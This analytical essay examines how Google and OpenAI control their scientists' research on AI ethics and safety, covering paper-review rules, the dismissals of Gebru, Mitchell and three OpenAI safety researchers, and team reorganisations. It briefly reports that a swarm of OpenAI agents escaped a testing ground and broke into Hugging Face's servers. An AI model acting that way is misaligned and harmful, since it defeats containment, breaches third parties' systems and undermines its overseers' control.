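A quality standard of this kind would justify telling authors to correct a number or add a missing reference, but not most of the edits that Reuters described. Nobody claimed that the draft on recommendation systems was inaccurate, and a more positive tone does not make a paper more rigorous. Google's lawyers and managers, who apply the standard, also work for the company whose products the papers discuss, whereas peer reviewers are usually outsiders with nothing to gain from a favourable result. Google's website promised its scientists "substantial" freedom, but that wording still allows the company to edit their papers a good deal.

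### The changes of 2021

On 19 February 2021, the day Google fired Mitchell, executives of its research division held a staff meeting about regaining trust. Reuters based *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* (2021) on an hour-long recording of it that two sources confirmed.

Maggie Johnson, the division's chief operating officer, said teams were already testing a questionnaire that would assess each project's risk and help scientists through the reviews. She said Google would introduce it everywhere by the end of June and that most papers would need no extra vetting. Dean conceded that the sensitive topics review "is and was confusing" and had asked Zoubin Ghahramani to clarify the rules. Ghahramani told staff that self-critical research causes discomfort and "we need to be comfortable with that discomfort".

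These plans dealt with the complaint that nobody understood the process. A questionnaire at the start should make managers less likely to object just before publication. But in the remarks Reuters reported, the executives did not promise to identify reviewers to authors, which Gebru had asked for. They also did not promise to stop lawyers from changing a paper's wording or to let authors appeal.

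At the end of the year, Google wrote in its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) that "after a prominent researcher left" it had updated its research review "to increase consistency and transparency". The passage did not name Gebru or explain the new procedure. Google also reported more than 3,300 research papers since 2018, over 500 of them on responsible innovation, and listed the environmental impact of large models among that year's subjects. So its scientists could still publish on a question that Gebru and her co-authors had raised, at least when their managers approved of the conclusions.

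The same document describes a separate system for deciding whether products comply with the AI Principles, a set of ethical commitments that Google adopted in 2018. In 2021 the senior executives at the top of that system decided that research on large language models could continue cautiously, but that Google should not launch one without a full review. The decision suggests that Google took some of the risks seriously internally, but it did not affect what scientists could tell people outside the company.

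### Publication rules since 2023

Google tightened its rules again after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, this time mainly to protect itself from competitors. In February 2023 Dean told his staff to hold off sharing their work outside the company, according to a Washington Post report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. Google's researchers had published nearly 500 studies since 2019, and some at the company thought those papers had helped OpenAI. Under the new policy, Google would release a paper only after it had a chance to use the findings in its own products, according to a summary of the Post's report in Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*.

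Google then merged Brain, the Ethical AI team's former lab, into its London-based lab DeepMind. Carlini stayed until March 2025, when he left for the rival company Anthropic. In a public note, *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that getting papers approved had become "considerably more difficult" over the past several years. He said he had managed to publish only because he was willing to "force my way through, regardless of what the rules say". He blamed DeepMind's leaders and praised his immediate managers. He wanted research on security flaws to be open by default, and scientific papers to be free of "the linguistic hedging of a legal brief", which is similar to his complaint of 2021. Carlini experienced the review process first-hand, but he chose not to publish the details and did not say which rules had changed.

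A few weeks later, the Financial Times reported that seven current and former DeepMind scientists had described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers needed several approvals, and certain papers had to wait six months, as summarised in *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). DeepMind blocked some work entirely, including sensitive information about Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, and comparisons in which Gemini did badly, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*.

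Delaying a paper to keep a new technique from competitors is ordinary business secrecy, but suppressing a comparison because Gemini lost is much closer to what Reuters found in 2020, and it deprives the public of information about a product people use. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reported that, according to the scientists, DeepMind had also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, so managers did not publish everything that made Google look better than its rival. TipRanks' *Google’s DeepMind Tightens Research Release Amid AI Competition* reported DeepMind's response that it still shared hundreds of papers a year. Two months earlier, Google (2025) had said in a report on responsible AI that it "remained committed to sharing what we learn".

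The Financial Times report of April 2025 appears to be the latest detailed public account of how Google approves papers. Google does not seem to have published the rules, the questionnaire or the list of sensitive topics, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 2020 review still exists under that name, or whether a scientist who wants to study bias in Google Search must still consult the public relations staff.

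The people in charge have since changed. In August 2026 Dean left Google, and Demis Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and reports directly to Pichai. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that a spokesperson said DeepMind would keep its "research autonomy", but the company did not explain what that meant for publishing.

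In November 2026 DeepMind employees in Britain protested against contract clauses that forbade many of them to criticise Google, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, which draws on Washington Post reporting. These clauses are separate from the approval of papers, though a scientist whose paper Google had blocked might hesitate to complain about it in public. For some employees the ban was for life. Google said that it did not enforce the ban against former staff and had removed the lifetime provision from new contracts, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Employees wanted the provision removed from existing contracts too.

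## The argument over corporate control of AI ethics research

The power to approve papers, the threat of dismissal and contract clauses like these give a company control over what its scientists study, publish and say. Gebru, Mitchell and others argue that this control distorts what the public learns about AI, even if nobody at the company lies.

### The critics' argument

The argument starts with funding, because a company that pays for research decides which questions get staff and computers. It can therefore steer a field without interfering with any individual paper. Asked about the state of American science in *Timnit Gebru*, a Scientific American interview (Satyanarayana, 2026), Gebru called her field "corporate-driven and sloppy". She said researchers were neglecting basic practices such as documenting their work and testing models on data not used to train them. A model trained on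 the test questions can score well from memory, which benefits whoever is selling it.

Gebru also thinks commercial priorities have changed the questions computer scientists ask. She liked computer science because it involved working out how to do a task with the least time, memory or other resources. Now, she said, researchers ask what they could do with all the data and chips in the world. She added that "you cannot innovate that way", which is hard to reconcile with how much the largest models can now do. Her complaint about sloppiness is also weak evidence against companies, since academics in a hurry to publish cut corners too. Her point about the choice of questions is stronger, and she and her co-authors had already made it in the Stochastic Parrots paper.

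Google also reviews its scientists' papers before publication. Mitchell had warned of censorship during this review, and Carlini's account of the lawyers' edits is the best evidence of it.

Finally, the company can dismiss the author. A scientist who has watched both leaders of the Ethical AI team lose their jobs may drop a risky project before proposing it. Gebru had endorsed a union as a way to protect AI researchers from retribution, VentureBeat reported, and by mid-January 2021 the Alphabet Workers Union had grown to 700 members.

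A finding that threatens a product can be blocked by the company's choice of projects, its review of papers or the author's fear of losing their job, while a flattering finding faces few such obstacles. The published research would therefore favour the company even if every paper were accurate. This account of the incentives is convincing, but it does not show how strongly the research favours the company, because a company may seldom use its control over projects, papers and jobs.

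### Tobacco and university money

Mohamed Abdalla, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, and Moustafa Abdalla of Harvard Medical School extended the argument to universities before Google dismissed either woman. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compared the well-studied conduct of tobacco companies with that of large technology companies today and found similar strategies. They described how a technology company can use research grants to look socially responsible, influence events and decisions at the universities it funds, shape the questions individual scientists ask, and find receptive academics who may be useful to it later. This matters for policy because governments rely on academics for advice about AI.

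The comparison explains how a company might influence people it does not employ and whose papers it never reviews. It is less useful for measuring how much influence a company has, because two industries can use the same methods with different results. Sponsoring a conference, for example, may bring a company publicity but no influence over research.

AI products are also harder than cigarettes for outsiders to study. Doctors could count lung cancers among smokers without a cigarette maker's help, but outsiders usually cannot inspect a commercial model's training data or test a version the company has not released. That makes industry influence more worrying in AI, because there is less independent evidence to correct it. It also makes company researchers harder to replace.

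Abdalla and Abdalla wanted universities to discuss whether accepting the money was appropriate, what they gave up in return, and what limits or conditions to set. They did not call for universities to refuse it outright.

An accusation against Harvard shows how hard such influence is to prove. Joan Donovan, who researches online misinformation, was working there on documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee. Donovan lost her position in 2023, after the university received $500 million from the charity of Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook's parent company, Meta. According to Marketplace's *Is Big Tech using philanthropy to influence universities* (2024), she accused Harvard officials of bowing to Meta, which Harvard denied. The money came from the charity, not Meta, and the timing does not prove that the donation led to her losing the position. But if Donovan is right,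 a university post protects researchers leaving Google less than they might hope.

### The replies

Company researchers have access that outsiders lack. They can examine a model before its release, ask the engineers how it works, and sometimes get it changed. The Ethical AI team helped change Gmail's suggested replies, which an outside critic could only have asked Google to do. Google gave access as its reason for a reorganisation in April 2024, when it announced in *Building for our AI future* that it was moving the Responsible AI teams in its research division to DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled".

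This is a good reason to have such researchers inside companies, but it answers only part of the complaint. A team can make a product safer for users without publishing anything, but a regulator, or a hospital choosing between two products, needs to know what the team found. The researchers' inside access helps these outsiders only if the researchers are allowed to report what they see.

Google also published a great deal of critical work, though its lawyers had heavily edited some of it. Google did not stop the Stochastic Parrots paper, because its co-author Bender did not work there. Google's managers controlled only whether the company's employees were named on it. Outside co-authors give a paper some protection that one written entirely by company staff would not have.

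A disputed dismissal does not prove suppression, either. Google had grounds to investigate Mitchell if she had sent files outside the company, whatever she thought of its research policy. Gebru's case is more closely connected to a paper, but short accounts still tend to simplify it. The description of an interview with her in Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026) states that Google fired her "for writing a paper" but leaves out her conditions for staying and her email to colleagues.

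On this point, Google's defenders are right about the individual cases but less right about their effects. Colleagues deciding whether to write something critical know that someone was dismissed and what that person had been saying, but not why. Even a justified dismissal can frighten them, especially when the company will not explain it.

### What would settle it

The critics have mostly relied on cases that someone complained about. Reuters learned of softened papers from people who were unhappy with the edits, so it's impossible to tell from its examples how common such edits were. A better test would be to take a random sample of papers submitted to Google's review and have readers rate how critical the draft and published version of each were, without knowing which was which. If papers about Google's products lost much more of their criticism than papers about competitors' products,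 the critics would have strong evidence. Ordinary legal caution would be the better explanation if reviewers toned down all the papers about equally.

Only the company has the drafts. Outsiders could instead compare papers on the same question by authors with and without industry money, but any difference would be hard to interpret. Companies may fund people who already agree with them, as Abdalla and Abdalla imply in their remark about receptive academics, in which case the money would not have changed anyone's conclusions. Comparing the same authors' papers from before and after they took an industry grant or a company job would be more informative.

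Neither method would find projects that nobody proposed. To learn about those, researchers would have to survey current and former staff in confidence about what they had decided not to study, and the answers would be rough. Still, Google could settle much of the argument over its own review by giving an outside group a single year's drafts, reviewers' comments and rejections.

### Proposed remedies

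Specialists in AI, law and policy told VentureBeat in December 2020 that Google's treatment of Gebru could help the case for stronger whistleblower protection for technology workers. Google employees asked Congress for such protection after Mitchell's firing. It would help people who report dangerous products or illegal practices, but it would do less about the edits Carlini described, because a lawyer who changes "dangers" to "risks" breaks no law. To cover those edits, Congress would have to protect scientists who disclose that a company altered their findings, and courts would then have to decide which alterations count.

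Some AI researchers tried to pressure Google by pledging not to review its scientists' papers for academic conferences. Peer review is one of the few things the company needs from outsiders. But the pledge would mainly hurt Google's scientists, including any who were trying to publish criticism of the company.

The same specialists expected the affair to strengthen the case for public funding of independent AI research. Platformer's *Four questions about Google's firing of Timnit Gebru* had a similar subtitle, about why the future of AI research "can't belong to the tech giants". Gebru's demand is stricter. She told Satyanarayana that "the funding needs to come from a different place", away from both corporations and the military, which would rule out public money from defence grants. She wants research to serve scientific curiosity and people's well-being.

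Gebru has tried to work this way at her Distributed AI Research Institute, which brings together academics, activists and engineers to do what Scientific American calls "community-rooted research". One of her models is Te Hiku Media, a small New Zealand company that builds tools for reviving a language. Te Hiku built its own computing cluster instead of renting capacity from Google or Amazon. Gebru said that "constraints breed innovation" and that her institute had tried to adopt some of Te Hiku's practices.

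Owning the computers matters because a group that criticises Google while renting its machines still depends on Google. An independent institute can also study much without anyone's permission. In August 2026 Gebru told Democracy Now! that the internet, from which AI systems learn, "represents hegemonic views", and that Wikipedia is "overwhelmingly Western and male". Anyone can check claims about Wikipedia, but a small institute would find it much harder to examine a company's unreleased model or find out what its engineers knew. That work needs company researchers or outsiders the company lets in, and both arrangements had problems in 2026.

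### Google moves its responsibility team

In late August 2026 Erin Woo reported in the Wall Street Journal that Google was moving DeepMind's AI responsibility unit, about 90 people, into its global affairs organisation, which runs lobbying and public policy. Woo had reviewed the internal email announcing the change, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). The unit's staff test whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and study chatbots' psychological effects on users. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dated the wider reorganisation to early September.

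Members of the unit told managers that the move would weaken their independence and let them see less of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but Google turned them down. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* describes a further worry that the unit would become worse at detecting threats. Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across all its models and products.

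Google's reported reply is plausible, since a central unit can apply one standard to Search, Gemini and everything else. Google had already put some responsibility teams into a central Trust and Safety group before its 2024 announcement. But the reply is hard to reconcile with the reason Google gave that year for moving other teams into DeepMind. If researchers work better when they are close to the people building the models, moving them to the lobbyists' side of the company would make their work worse, and Google did not address this in its reported reply.

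The staff's concern about independence has a precedent. Under the sensitive topics review of 2020, researchers had to consult the policy department about certain projects. The responsibility unit would now belong to the organisation that runs public policy, whose job includes persuading governments that Google's products are safe enough. An employee there who found that a model gives useful advice on nerve agents would have to report it to managers who have reason to wish the finding were false.

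None of this shows that anyone has suppressed a finding. Google dismissed nobody in the reported move, and the staff's objections were predictions. They would look justified if the unit lost access to models before release, or if policy managers began deciding what it could publish. Google's *AI responsibility update 2026* (2026) describes the company's governance as "multi-layered", with particular attention to AI agents and the most advanced models. Several layers of review are better than one, but the advantage is smaller if the reviewers all report to people with the same interests.

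It did not help that three weeks earlier, when Hassabis gave up daily control of DeepMind, Pichai had told staff, "We have to accelerate all this work" (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026).

### OpenAI fires three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. It later named them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI told the Journal that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust its work required. The company did not say what the information was or who had received it.

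The three replied with a public letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. The Associated Press covered the letter in a report that ABC News carried as *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing ground and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the company Mitchell had joined after Google. Korbak said that "talking to METR" was his job and that he had received no further details.

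Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve people's ability to monitor AI. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired all three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". OpenAI denied this on 9 October, saying the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that the researchers had violated clear policies.

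The two sides may disagree less about what happened than about what the researchers were allowed to do. Korbak had good reason to talk to an investigator his employer had invited, but permission to talk is not permission to share every document. Balesni's defence includes the concession that he shared material, and depends entirely on what was left in it. OpenAI could answer most of these questions by describing the kind of information involved and the rule that covered it, without publishing the information.

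Like Google in Mitchell's case, OpenAI accused critics of mishandling confidential material and withheld the details outsiders would need to judge the accusation. But Mitchell was searching email for evidence of discrimination against a colleague, which was not part of her research, whereas Korbak and Balesni say they were doing the work OpenAI had assigned them. Korbak has named the organisation he spoke to, while nobody has publicly identified the external accounts in Mitchell's case. Korbak and Balesni answered the accusation publicly within about a week, but Mitchell said very little about the files. Google described its case to reporters during its investigation, and OpenAI's first reported statement came after its own investigation.

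If the researchers' account is right, these differences make the OpenAI case more troubling for outside evaluation as a remedy. An evaluator with access to a company's systems still depends on employees to explain them and to point out what the evaluator has missed. Dent (2026), in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, reported that the three researchers feared a "chilling" effect on those who remain. They were also concerned about how OpenAI had discussed the firings internally and externally, and urged the company to keep its promise to let in third-party safety monitors.
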